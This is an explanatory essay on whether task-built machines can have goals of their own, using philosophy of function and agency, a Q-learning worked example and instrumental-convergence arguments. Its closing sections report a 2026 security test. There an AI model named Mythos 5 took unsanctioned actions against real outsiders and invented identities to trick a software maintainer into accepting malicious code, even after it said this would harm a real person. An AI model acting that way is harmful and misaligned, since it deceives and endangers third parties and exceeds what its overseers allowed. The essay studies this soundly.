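# Whether machines built to serve can have goals of their own

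## What the question asks

The question is whether a machine built to do a job could come to pursue something nobody built it for, and whether it would then be acting or only appear to be. Philosophers of action and of biology supply most of the vocabulary, AI researchers supply the recent cases, and fiction writers have explored the question since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" in 1920. Much of the difficulty comes from the words "goal", "own" and "real", which each have several meanings. An invented case helps to distinguish these meanings.

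### The robot at the charging point

A hospital buys a wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Between runs it recharges in a service corridor, at a dock it shares with two cleaning machines. After some months the porters notice that it has begun to guard the dock. It parks across the entrance when its battery is full. When a cleaning machine comes near, it rolls forward to block the way, and when a porter pushes it aside, it comes back. Then the hospital installs pneumatic tubes and stops sending the robot orders. Nobody switches it off, and it goes on guarding the dock.

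This could be a fault. A worn sensor might report an obstacle whenever the robot tries to leave the corridor, sending it back to the same spot, and the porters may be mistaking this for "guarding". An easy check would be to move the dock ten metres and see whether the robot follows it or keeps blocking the old patch of floor.

Guarding the dock could also be a means to the task. A robot with a flat battery can't deliver anything, so guarding the dock may increase the number of deliveries. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) uses the term "instrumental goals" for goals that nobody programmed into an AI system but that help it reach the goals its programmers gave it. If the robot guards the dock only for this reason, it should stop when guarding no longer helps it make deliveries. Researchers could test this by giving the robot a second dock that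 no other machine can use, or by making it choose between guarding and an urgent delivery.

If the robot still guards the dock after deliveries end, that is good but not decisive evidence that guarding has become a goal of its own, since a means has no point once its end is gone. The robot may have no way to register that deliveries are over, and if it still predicts an order for eight tomorrow morning, it has the same use for a full battery as before. Or the guarding may be a habit. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes goal-directed control, in which a system works out which actions lead to valuable outcomes, from habitual control, in which it has learned values for the actions themselves. A robot acting from habit could keep blocking the corridor without representing any outcome of doing so. Before calling the guarding a new goal, one would want evidence that the robot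 has adjusted to the end of deliveries in other ways, finds new means of keeping others off the dock when the old ones fail, and would have given up deliveries to keep them off.

Even then, "fault" might be a fair word. For the hospital, the robot is failing either way, and a worn sensor might have started the months of learning that led to the new goal.

### Function, task and goal

A machine can have both a function and a goal, because the two words describe different things. A function is what a thing or one of its parts is for, as a heart is for pumping blood and a can opener is for opening cans. The thing or part fails if it can't do this. Philosophers dispute what gives a thing its function. An assigned task is the job that a machine's makers or users set for it. A goal is an outcome that the system itself steers towards, adjusting its behaviour when circumstances change.

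Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats functions and goals as two different ways a thing can be subject to a standard. A heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it pursues no goal. He argues that the same is true of AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. A glacier has neither a function nor a goal, since there is nothing it could fail at. Dung's test for a minimal goal is whether a system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them against disturbance. Bacteria pass this test, but a pocket calculator fails because it does not seek out or maintain any state, and describing it as wanting the right answer does not help predict what it will display.

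The two accounts differ on intermediate cases. Dung accepts that a chess program can have goals, such as capturing the queen. Butlin also requires a history of learning, so a machine that plans flawlessly from a model its programmers supplied would not qualify. Dung's looser notion is the better starting point, if only because it does not rule out the hospital robot before anyone has examined it.

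Agency, in its most basic sense, is the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Minimal agency is the least a system must do to count as acting, and it requires no reflection, language or moral responsibility. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a scheme that the philosopher Jeff Sebo presented at a meeting of philosophers and AI researchers in May 2026. Sebo's minimal agents behave in a goal-directed way, interact with their surroundings and adapt with some autonomy. Intentional agents also have beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agents can examine those and revise them in the light of reasons. The robot at the dock may be a minimal agent, and it could be one even if nobody could blame it or sue it.

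### What training scored and what the robot steers towards

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes an agent's design objectives from its goals, a distinction that phrases like "what the robot is for" obscure. Design objectives are what designers or a process of selection made the agent good at, while goals are what the agent itself is trying to achieve. Insects keep complex societies running because evolution gave them suitable instincts, but no ant is trying to make its colony succeed. Likewise, a program could gain power by trading stocks well without having power as a goal.

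In the hospital, what the managers want, what the developers rewarded and what the robot steers towards can all differ. The managers want medicines to reach patients. The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is adjusted according to a numerical reward, and they rewarded something slightly different, such as arriving at ward doors within ten minutes. The robot may steer towards those arrivals or towards a full battery, or it may have nothing that should be called a goal. If the robots that kept their batteries full during training were also the ones that arrived on time, nobody could have told these possibilities apart by watching. The difference shows only when charging conflicts with delivering.

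### Three senses of "own"

Even if the tests support attributing a goal to a robot, people will still disagree about whether the goal is the robot's *own*, and they will often mean different things by the word. A goal is *new* if its content differs from the assigned task and it is not merely a means to that task. It is *underived* if it counts as a goal independently of what a maker or user intended. It is *endorsed* if the system accepts it on reflection.

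A typing error can give a robot a goal that is new but not its own in any other sense. Suppose the robot runs on an old-fashioned planner, with a slot where engineers enter places to keep clear. An engineer means to type the code for a fire door but types the code for the dock. The robot now keeps other machines away from the dock, adapting as hospital traffic changes, though nobody meant to give it that job. But the entry seems to count as a goal only because the engineers decided that the planner's slot would specify targets, much as a blue line on a map counts as a river because mapmakers decided so. (Whether every machine's goals depend on people in this way is the subject of a large debate about derived intentionality.) The robot also does not endorse the goal if it cannot review the entry.

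A pig that hunts truffles for a farmer has a goal that is underived but not new. The pig wants exactly what the farmer wants it to find, but its appetite does not come from the farmer's intentions, and it has never reflected on what it wants. A robot that learned through reward to get medicines to wards might be in the same position, if Butlin is right that a system's own history of learning can give it goals. However, people chose the robot's reward, and it is unclear how much that matters.

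Illustrating endorsement on its own requires an imaginary machine. All its goals get their standing from its engineers, but it can examine the goal of delivering medicines, compare it with others and accept it. This idea of endorsement is modelled on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, his account says that a person "identifies" with a desire when they want to have it and want it to move them. Some philosophers would object that nothing could reflect like this unless its thoughts were already underived. They may be right, but that would be a substantive claim about reflection, not part of what "endorsed" means.

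Much of the disagreement comes from mixing these up. At the May 2026 meeting Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued, in Facal's summary, that the goals of AI agents remain "externally assigned rather than self-generated". A robot that guards its dock for no one's benefit would be a counterexample if that is a claim about content, but not if it is a claim about standing, because the typing error could explain the robot's goal. Sebo warned at the same meeting against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whom biology and upbringing also shape. This raises a different point, that a goal someone's parents instilled can still be that person's own, presumably because the grown person accepts it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people mostly specify the goals of present systems from outside, but add that agency doesn't require this, since animals and humans revise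 their final goals as well as their plans.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) denies that AI systems have agency because their intentions come from outside and their behaviour is deterministic, and it lists conscious decision and responsibility among the things agency implies. A reader who accepts the conclusion still cannot tell which missing feature justifies it. The word "autonomous" is similarly unclear. The philosopher Fabio Tollon distinguishes the engineer's use, for a system that can act without substantive human control, from the moral use, which has traditionally grounded responsibility. The robot at the dock is autonomous in the engineer's sense, but that doesn't show whether it is autonomous in the moral sense.

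### Two senses of "real"

"Is the agency real?" can mean "Is there any fact here beyond how we describe the machine?" A porter says that the robot wants the dock, while an engineer can describe the same machine as motor commands that follow from sensor readings, without mentioning wanting. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict on agency depends on the observer's choices, such as where to draw the boundary of the system and which of its goals to count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as aiming at 20 degrees, and a rock as aiming to roll downhill. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than the system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have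 free will?*, also thinks that agency is a real capacity. If a system can be successfully explained in terms of beliefs and goals, he takes that as evidence of agency but not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive.

The question can also ask whether machines' goals, if they have any, are the same kind of thing as the goals of animals and people. Chai and Railton compare a sponge larva, which swims towards light and dodges threats, with a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust. They see little reason to deny either some claim to agency, since both differ fundamentally from a grain of sand in a current. Xabier Barandiaran, another speaker in Facal's report, holds instead that genuine agents are things for which some outcomes matter and which keep themselves going through exchange with their surroundings.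 In his view, this includes organisms but not current AI systems.

One can answer yes to either question and no to the other. A follower of Barandiaran could grant that there is a plain fact about what the robot steers towards, but deny that it is the sort of fact found in a dog guarding a bone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks agency is nothing more than the success of such predictions may say the opposite, that robot and dog are alike because there is no further fact to find in either.

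### Why surprising behaviour is not enough

Surprise depends on what observers expected, so it doesn't show whether something has goals of its own. A random-number generator constantly surprises people but has no goals. List's friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it.

The same behaviour can also fit many different goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze. It might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to hunger, or cheese to claim now and eat later, and all of these goals can produce the same path. The robot might likewise be guarding the dock, its battery level or an empty corridor. Abel and colleagues cite an extreme case from research on inferring rewards from behaviour. If the reward is zero in every state, every course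 of action earns the same total, so whatever the system did was optimal. No observation can therefore rule out the hypothesis that it was pursuing this reward. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but the mouse example doesn't support a conclusion that strong. An experimenter who can't identify a goal exactly can still rule out most of the candidates, for example by moving the dock.

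Anecdotes about misbehaving AI need careful interpretation. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recall the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and for a while researchers in the field were excited. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Few of the researchers had asked what more mundane process might produce the same results. Summerfield and colleagues want those who study misbehaving AI to run control conditions and state what the mundane explanation would be. They also point out that AI agents already take steps nobody asked for, such as downloading a software library to finish a coding job.

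More alarming behavior can also be a means to an existing goal rather than a new goal. Fourie describes a security test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. He reads this as anecdotal evidence of an instrumental goal, because the deception served the objective the model had in the test.

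With good controls, the hospital could find out which outcome its robot steers towards, but both questions about reality would remain open. Butlin imagines engineers training one system to copy every move of another that learned by trial and reward. The two behave alike, but on his account only the original is an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to the results of its actions. He may be wrong, but watching the two systems for longer would not show that.

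Whether the robot is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the robot, is a separate question. None of the tests at the dock involves consciousness. List holds that choice and control could exist without experience, and vice versa. Dung also defines agency without reference to consciousness, and admits that this is controversial. Theories that include consciousness tend to do so when comparing machines with animals and people. They may require that a goal matter to whoever has it, and add that nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing. Either premise can be accepted without the other. According to the Stanford entry, Barandiaran and his co-authors ascribe minimal agency to bacteria because of their metabolism, without appealing to feeling.

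## What separates a goal from a function

Philosophers disagree about what gives an artifact its function. On most theories, though, people can change a machine's function without altering the machine, which is the main reason to distinguish functions from goals. If hospital porters began using an idle robot to prop open a fire door, the robot would have a function again, but nobody would have learned anything about any goals it has.

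### What gives a machine its function

People can use an electric guitar to play licks or to smash loudspeakers. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, uses this example to show that nobody can work out an artifact's function from its physical make-up alone, since the guitar's make-up allows both uses and doesn't determine which is the proper one. Something outside the guitar has to determine that, and theories of function differ over what it is. Two kinds of case are good for testing these theories. In cases of malfunction, a thing keeps a function that it can't perform. A worn-out light bulb, for example, is still for giving light. In cases of reuse, a thing gains a new function. People used to take aspirin as a painkiller, and according to Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, they now take it mainly to prevent blood clots.

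The simplest theory is that an object has the function of doing something if a person designs, makes or uses it with the intention that it do that. This theory allows for malfunction, because a dead bulb was still bought to give light. Whether it can explain reuse depends on whose intentions count. Spencer Silver, whose glue ended up on Post-it notes, was trying to develop a super-strong adhesive, so the inventor's intentions can't be the only ones that matter. But if anyone's intentions count, it becomes too easy to give an object a function. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who glues matchsticks together to make a spacecraft, and denies that the result is one. Artiga imagines deciding, from an armchair, that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest. Some objects also seem to have functions that nobody intends. A totem pole may have the function of strengthening a group's identity even if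 no member of the group ever thought of it that way.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood. But a leak in a gas hose may also be there because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. Butlin repeats this example, from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, as a reason to want a narrower definition, since poisoning repairmen isn't the leak's function.

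Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) narrows the idea by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and exists partly because they did it. This is the best available account of malfunction. A defective can opener may be unable to open a can, but opening cans is still its function because people modeled it on openers that worked. Millikan adds that a thing can also take its function from whatever produced it. An inventor's intention has the function of getting something done, and the invention inherits that function, so even the first zipper could have the function of fastening clothes.

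Reuse is harder for Millikan to explain. The robot at the fire door isn't a copy of earlier doorstops and wasn't built to be one, so on this rough definition it doesn't have the function of holding the door, however well it does so. The definition also implies something many readers find absurd. If scattered molecules came together by chance into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump but have no function, because it has no history. Millikan accepts this and compares the heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but has the wrong structure.

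In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins defines a thing's function by the part it plays in a larger system, regardless of its history. A worker's function on an assembly line is whatever they contribute that helps explain how the line as a whole makes its product. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2025 paper that surveys the competing accounts, gives the similar example of a spam filter's role in an email system. Cummins's theory easily explains reuse, since a thing that moves into a new system can take on a new role there. It has trouble explaining malfunction, because it requires that the part be capable of doing the job. A dead bulb can't produce light, so it would have no lighting function to fail at.

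Cummins knew that people talk about the functions of broken things, but he set such talk aside because it refers to the intentions of designers and users, which don't help a scientist explain a brain. Millikan replies that Cummins has explained what it is to function *as* something, which differs from having a purpose. For example, clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but they never malfunction. This distinction seems right, and it makes the two accounts less opposed than they first appear.

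Artiga combines intention with reproduction. A paradigm case meets two conditions: people have reproduced things of that type partly because those things have a certain effect, and someone with control over this particular thing designs, makes or intends to use it for that effect. Hammers meet both conditions. An amulet against the evil eye meets only the intention condition, because no amulet has ever worked, and the totem pole meets only the reproduction condition. Meeting just one condition is enough for a function, though a marginal one. The requirement of control rules out the bird's nest in Paris.

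De Ridder wants some evidence that a thing could do its job before anyone credits it with that function. Artiga disagrees, citing a homeopathic flu remedy so diluted that essentially none of its duck liver remains. Scientists who complain that it doesn't work still take for granted that it is for treating illness. This is a fair point about remedies, but the matchstick spacecraft is still a problem for Artiga, because his view implies that it has the function of a real spacecraft.

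His theory is probably the most useful of the four for machines. Under this theory, holding doors becomes a marginal function of the robot on the afternoon when the porters first use it as a doorstop. If a manufacturer began to build more like it because it held doors so well, that function would become central.

### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett describes a machine whose function changes when it is moved. An American drinks machine contains a device for accepting US quarters. When someone drops in a quarter, the device enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine takes the coin. A good enough metal slug puts the device into the same state. Engineers would call that a mistake, but nothing in the device makes it one. The device counts as detecting quarters, rather than quarters-or-slugs, only because of the shared intentions of the people who design, own and use it.

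Now someone installs the device in Panama. A standard vending machine can't distinguish US quarters from Panama's 1966–1984 quarter-balboas, because American mints struck both from the same stock. So the device accepts the quarter-balboas by going into the same state as before. In Panama, however, the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and accepting a US quarter is an error. The device has a new function without any change to its wiring.

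Dennett thinks that when the coin detector gets its new function depends on how it came to be there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it would accept quarter-balboas, then it correctly detects the first one it accepts. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although that can change as soon as someone notices how useful the device is. Dennett counts Millikan as an ally here, which requires a fairly relaxed idea of selection, since the franchise holder chose the device but didn't copy it. He also asks whether a memory would make a difference, such as a counter that still shows the device's ten years of American coins. It is hard to see why the counter would make the device keep its old function, since the count doesn't affect which coins it accepts.

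A new function like this one is not a new goal. The device does not steer towards any coin in either country. If customers learn to make better slugs, the engineers design a finer sensor, while the old device goes on accepting slugs. A goal shows in behaviour, so moving the dock was a sensible experiment on the hospital robot. But no experiment on the coin device alone could show whether it was for quarters or quarter-balboas, so one has to ask about its owners to find out.

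A machine can also lose its function without any change in what it steers towards, as the robot did when the hospital ended deliveries. Dennett makes a larger claim, that human thoughts get their meaning in much the same way as state Q. He defends it with a story about a robot built to protect a sleeper for centuries, but Dretske and others reject the conclusion.

### Learning what a state indicates

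The philosopher Fred Dretske asked when behaviour counts as action, by which he meant behaviour that thought governs. The coin device seems to come close. It has an inner state that goes along with the presence of a certain coin, and the state causes it to do the fitting thing. What it lacks, on Dretske's account, is a history of learning. As Butlin sets the account out, a piece of behaviour is an action only if it comes about through a route that meets three conditions:

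1. The system has inner states of some type that correlate with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

A bird pecking about might come across some red pellets. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird gradually learns to peck when it is in that state. If the state had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the bird would not have formed the habit. So the link between the state and red pellets helps explain why the state now causes pecking. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, making it something like a belief, and that the bird acts on it because of what it represents.

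The third condition excludes the coin device. In that device, too, a correlation explains why an inner state has its effects, but only because engineers knew about the correlation and wired the device accordingly. A thermostat fails for the same reason, as does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Other accounts are less strict. Abel and colleagues describe one that doesn't require learning, under which a thermostat has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and selects its outputs adaptively to pursue that goal.

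Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet, because the picture-sorting program AlexNet meets them. During training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of its categories. The training procedure then adjusts the network's connections to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". It causes that output because it correlates with pandas, since otherwise training would have weakened the connection. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal.

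A follower of Dretske could reply that AlexNet is an agent, but a very dull one. Butlin objects that nobody would naturally describe it that way, which would be a weak argument on its own. But he also identifies something that the bird's learning can involve and AlexNet's can't.

### Learning an action for its later effects

AlexNet learned from correct answers, and its label for one picture had no influence on which picture came next. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward but isn't told what the best move would have been, and its moves affect the situations it meets afterwards. A 2015 program called DQN learned to play Atari games about as well as people do, using only the pixels on the screen and the score. In such games, a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a place with many points, so a program that chooses moves only for their immediate points will do badly.

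DQN used a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, written Q(s,a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it works out how wrong the estimate was, using a formula for what programmers call the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)

R is the reward the program has just received. Q(s',a') is the estimated value of the best action available in its new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. R + γQ(s',a') is a new estimate of the value of the action just taken, and subtracting the old estimate gives the error.

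Suppose the hospital robot learns in this way and is rewarded only for deliveries. With its battery low, it turns into the service corridor and reaches the dock. The turn earns no reward, so R = 0. The best next action is to plug in, which the program values at 10 because deliveries have tended to follow. If γ = 0.9 and the program had valued the turn at 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The turn was worth more than the program had estimated, so the program raises its estimate.

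Programs usually correct only part of the error at a time. Correcting a tenth of it raises the estimate from 4 to 4.5, and if the robot keeps trying the corridor occasionally, the estimate climbs towards 9. Suppose the robot could instead use its last charge for one short delivery worth 5 and then stop. Early in training it would prefer the delivery, since 5 is more than 4, but it would prefer the corridor once that estimate passed 5. Earlier moves gain value too. The estimate for the move that brings the robot to the mouth of the corridor climbs towards 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, although neither that move nor the turn has ever earned a reward.

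Butlin adds to Dretske's account that an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively because of learning, and that this learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The learning must respond to information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to bring about more of some kind of feedback over a whole stretch of activity. AlexNet's training could not meet this requirement, because labelling a picture "panda" doesn't lead to an easier picture, and the training procedure would not take that effect into account if it did.

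Butlin uses the amendment to explain how goals differ from functions. Natural selection and training both preserve features because of their effects, so both can give features functions. For example, some of AlexNet's connections may have the function of picking out pandas. A goal, however, belongs to a whole system, because the whole system has to act, encounter the results and act again.

On Butlin's account, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. But a program can be an agent without representing where its actions lead. In Monte Carlo control, for example, a program plays many complete rounds, averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and then favours the actions with the higher averages. It never stores where each action leads. Butlin still counts it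 as an agent, because where its actions led affected the total rewards and therefore what it learned.

The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that a classifier that merely fits its data has no goal, but one that gives double weight to one class has a preference. On Butlin's account, the extra weight would make no difference, because the classifier still doesn't choose a label because of its later effects.

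Q-learning gives values to actions, which is what Dung calls habitual control. If the robot at the dock learned by Q-learning, it could therefore satisfy Butlin's account while blocking the corridor out of habit. Butlin concedes that he isn't describing what makes an animal's behaviour goal-directed rather than habitual. So a robot can pass his test without having acquired the new goal of guarding the dock. Passing it shows that the robot's behaviour serves some goal, most obviously getting the rewards that shaped it.

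Other accounts require more. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) suggests that systems which search ahead with a model of their surroundings may act for reasons, a richer kind of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires something similar of every agent, which must be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. DQN would seem to fall short of that standard. The philosopher Nicholas Shea adds a requirement of coherence. A person who wants both food and social status needs some way of keeping the pursuit of one from ruining the other. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea points out that this need grows as a system's ways of choosing become more complex. The robot would meet this requirement better by guarding the dock in a way that left time for urgent deliveries than by switching between the two and managing neither.

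For language models, Butlin's test gives a different result now than it did in 2022. Butlin judged then that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because during training its outputs had no effect on its later inputs. Developers have since added another kind of training, described in *How to Count AIs* (2026), in which they give a model problems with checkable answers, such as code that must pass a series of tests, and reward it for solving them. A model working through a long problem reads its own earlier steps, so its outputs do affect its later inputs, and the reward depends on the answer they lead to. This looks very close to what the test requires. *How to Count AIs* concludes that such a system has its own goals, but traces those goals partly to the instructions of developers and users, so "own" can't mean "independent of people" here.

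LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* similarly describes reinforcement learning as pushing models away from predicting human text and towards acting as coherent agents. It is "not obvious" that programs that merely use a language model to pick their next step are agents, according to the PhilPeople abstract for another of Butlin's papers.

### Why should learning count and design not?

In 1991 Dennett asked Dretske why, if an inner state correlates with something in the world and causes fitting behaviour, it should matter whether learning, evolution or an engineer set up the connection. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and scarlet gilias would be agents. Butlin rightly finds this unsatisfying, because it gives a motive for adding the requirement but no reason to believe it.

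Dretske's better answer is that agents need some independence from what their designers knew. A robot programmed to run through one maze makes all the right turns, but the programmer worked them out. If someone moves a wall, the robot drives into it. A robot that learned its way around has used information it gathered itself. Dretske took this idea to an extreme in 1993, when he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. That can't be right, because people can build a machine that then learns.

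The argument from independence works against the maze robot, but less well against a planner that receives a map and works out its own routes. Butlin excludes planners because they have little autonomy, yet he counts a trained network as an agent even after engineers have frozen it so it can no longer learn, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. If the hospital moves its pharmacy, the planner finds a new route as soon as it is given a new map, while the frozen network may keep heading for the old counter. If adjusting to change is the mark of a goal, there is a stronger case that the planner has one than that the network does.

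Butlin could answer that a standard of success has to come from somewhere. The network's comes from its history of learning, whereas the planner's comes entirely from its programmers. But this is a reason to doubt that the planner's goal is its own, and not much of a reason to doubt that it has one. Learning is the usual way for a machine to acquire a goal that nobody wrote into it, but it needn't be part of what it is to have a goal.

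Relying on history also causes trouble with copies. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" story, chance produces a perfect replica of a person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the story as a challenge to theories that base meaning on a history of selection or successful use, and treats it as especially relevant to artificial systems. Butlin accepts that the replica would not at first be an agent. Replicas of people are fantasy, but people copy software every day. Suppose a hospital chain copies one robot's trained network into fifty other robots. The copies' behaviour still results from the original learning, so they presumably count as agents, whereas fifty new networks trained only to imitate the first robot's moves would not.

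One response is to let more kinds of history set the standard by which a system's behaviour succeeds or fails. Shea's theory allows three: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the system's own persistence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this theory to examine what a language model's training could supply. Shea's theory answers part of Dennett's question because it counts evolution as well as learning, but it still does not include design by an engineer.

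### Whose goal is the reward?

Even if a machine can acquire a goal through learning, engineers chose the reward it learns from. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) similarly argues that maximising reward is an end imposed on an AI system from outside. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on because people gave the wood that use. Silicon has no more tendency of its own to serve users than wood has to form a bed.

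The comparison with a bed fits the coin device well, but it fits a machine that learns from reward less well. A bed's wood doesn't change in response to how well people sleep on it, whereas the robot's network changes in response to results, and the robot then finds its way to the dock by routes that its engineers never specified. A machine can also have a goal even if something else fixed its reward. The bird inherited its taste for red pellets rather than choosing it, yet few people would conclude that it isn't really after the pellets.

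Butlin's own definition gives a defender of the bed comparison a better argument. It requires learning that has the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback. Natural selection gave the bird's learning that function, but Butlin allows that the function of the robot's learning method can come from its designers. The robot's goal would then depend on a function that depends on somebody's intentions, and an underived goal is not supposed to depend on intentions in this way. One could weaken the definition to require only that the learning in fact tends to increase reward. The robot would meet this definition whatever its designers intended, but Butlin could no longer use function to determine what the learning is supposed to achieve or when it has gone wrong.

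*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent trained on a reward function may not adopt that function as its goal. For example, a hospital robot rewarded in training for reaching its destinations might instead aim to keep its battery full.

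## How a machine built for one task comes to pursue something else

A hospital delivery robot could come to seek a full battery in several ways, not all of which would give it a new goal. It might work out that it needs power to make deliveries. Its training might have rewarded deliveries but left it seeking charge. Its designers might have let it choose its own targets, or it might have changed after the hospital began using it.

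### Means that serve almost any task

The robot would need a charged battery to mop floors, just as it does to carry medicines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point as "instrumental convergence", arguing that a few means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. If so, people could predict some of what a capable machine will do without knowing what it is for.

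A toy calculation shows where the prediction comes from. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal makes exactly one of the four outcomes best, and each is equally likely to be the best, then staying on has a three in four chance of being the right choice. If staying on gave the robot 99 outcomes to choose from, the chance would be 99 in 100.

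The weak point is the assumption that every goal is equally likely. A hospital robot's goals aren't chosen at random. If the developers rewarded it for parking and powering down at the end of each shift, they made the one goal that favours switching off much more likely than the rest. The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of avoiding shutdown. A robot that dodges the engineer who has come to switch it off loses delivery time and probably spends longer in the workshop.

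The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power is a useful means to most goals a machine might have from the claim that very intelligent machines will pursue power. The second claim needs further premises about which goals such machines will have and how rational they will be. Richard Ngo similarly narrows the argument, which he thinks applies only to agents whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from more power and who would pursue those goals to extremes. For example, a robot concerned only with its next delivery needs a charged battery but wouldn't benefit from a second power station.

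Ngo also doubts that human ambition is good evidence for the argument. People may seek influence because evolution gave them a taste for it directly, not because they reasoned about what it would be useful for. Ambition would then instead be an example of a means to reproduction becoming an end for the people who have it.

So we should not be surprised if a delivery robot guards its dock, but the argument gives much less reason to expect the robot to take over the hospital. How far a machine will go to secure a means to its goal is partly an empirical question, and a test in July 2026 gave some evidence.

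### The July 2026 security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. That month it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, which had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models acted against real people and organisations outside the test in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model in Fourie's example, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. The worst was the attack Fourie describes, which failed because the software project's maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had given the models internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards, so the figures don't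 describe ordinary use.

AISI concluded that the model did all this to complete the task. Nobody had either told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat it as impossible within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

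The model might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. To check this, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted it in a simulation from just before the attack. They added evidence to its notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with sixteen additions it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm.

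In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, against 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so their restraint may not carry over to real work.

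The attack looks like a means to finish the task. When Mythos 5 held back in the new scenarios, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles. Its bad arguments about the maintainer also all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack an acceptable way to finish. A system with the goal of harming a real person would have had no use for that conclusion. The researchers suspect that the model's drive to complete tasks distorted its reasoning, although they call their evidence indirect.

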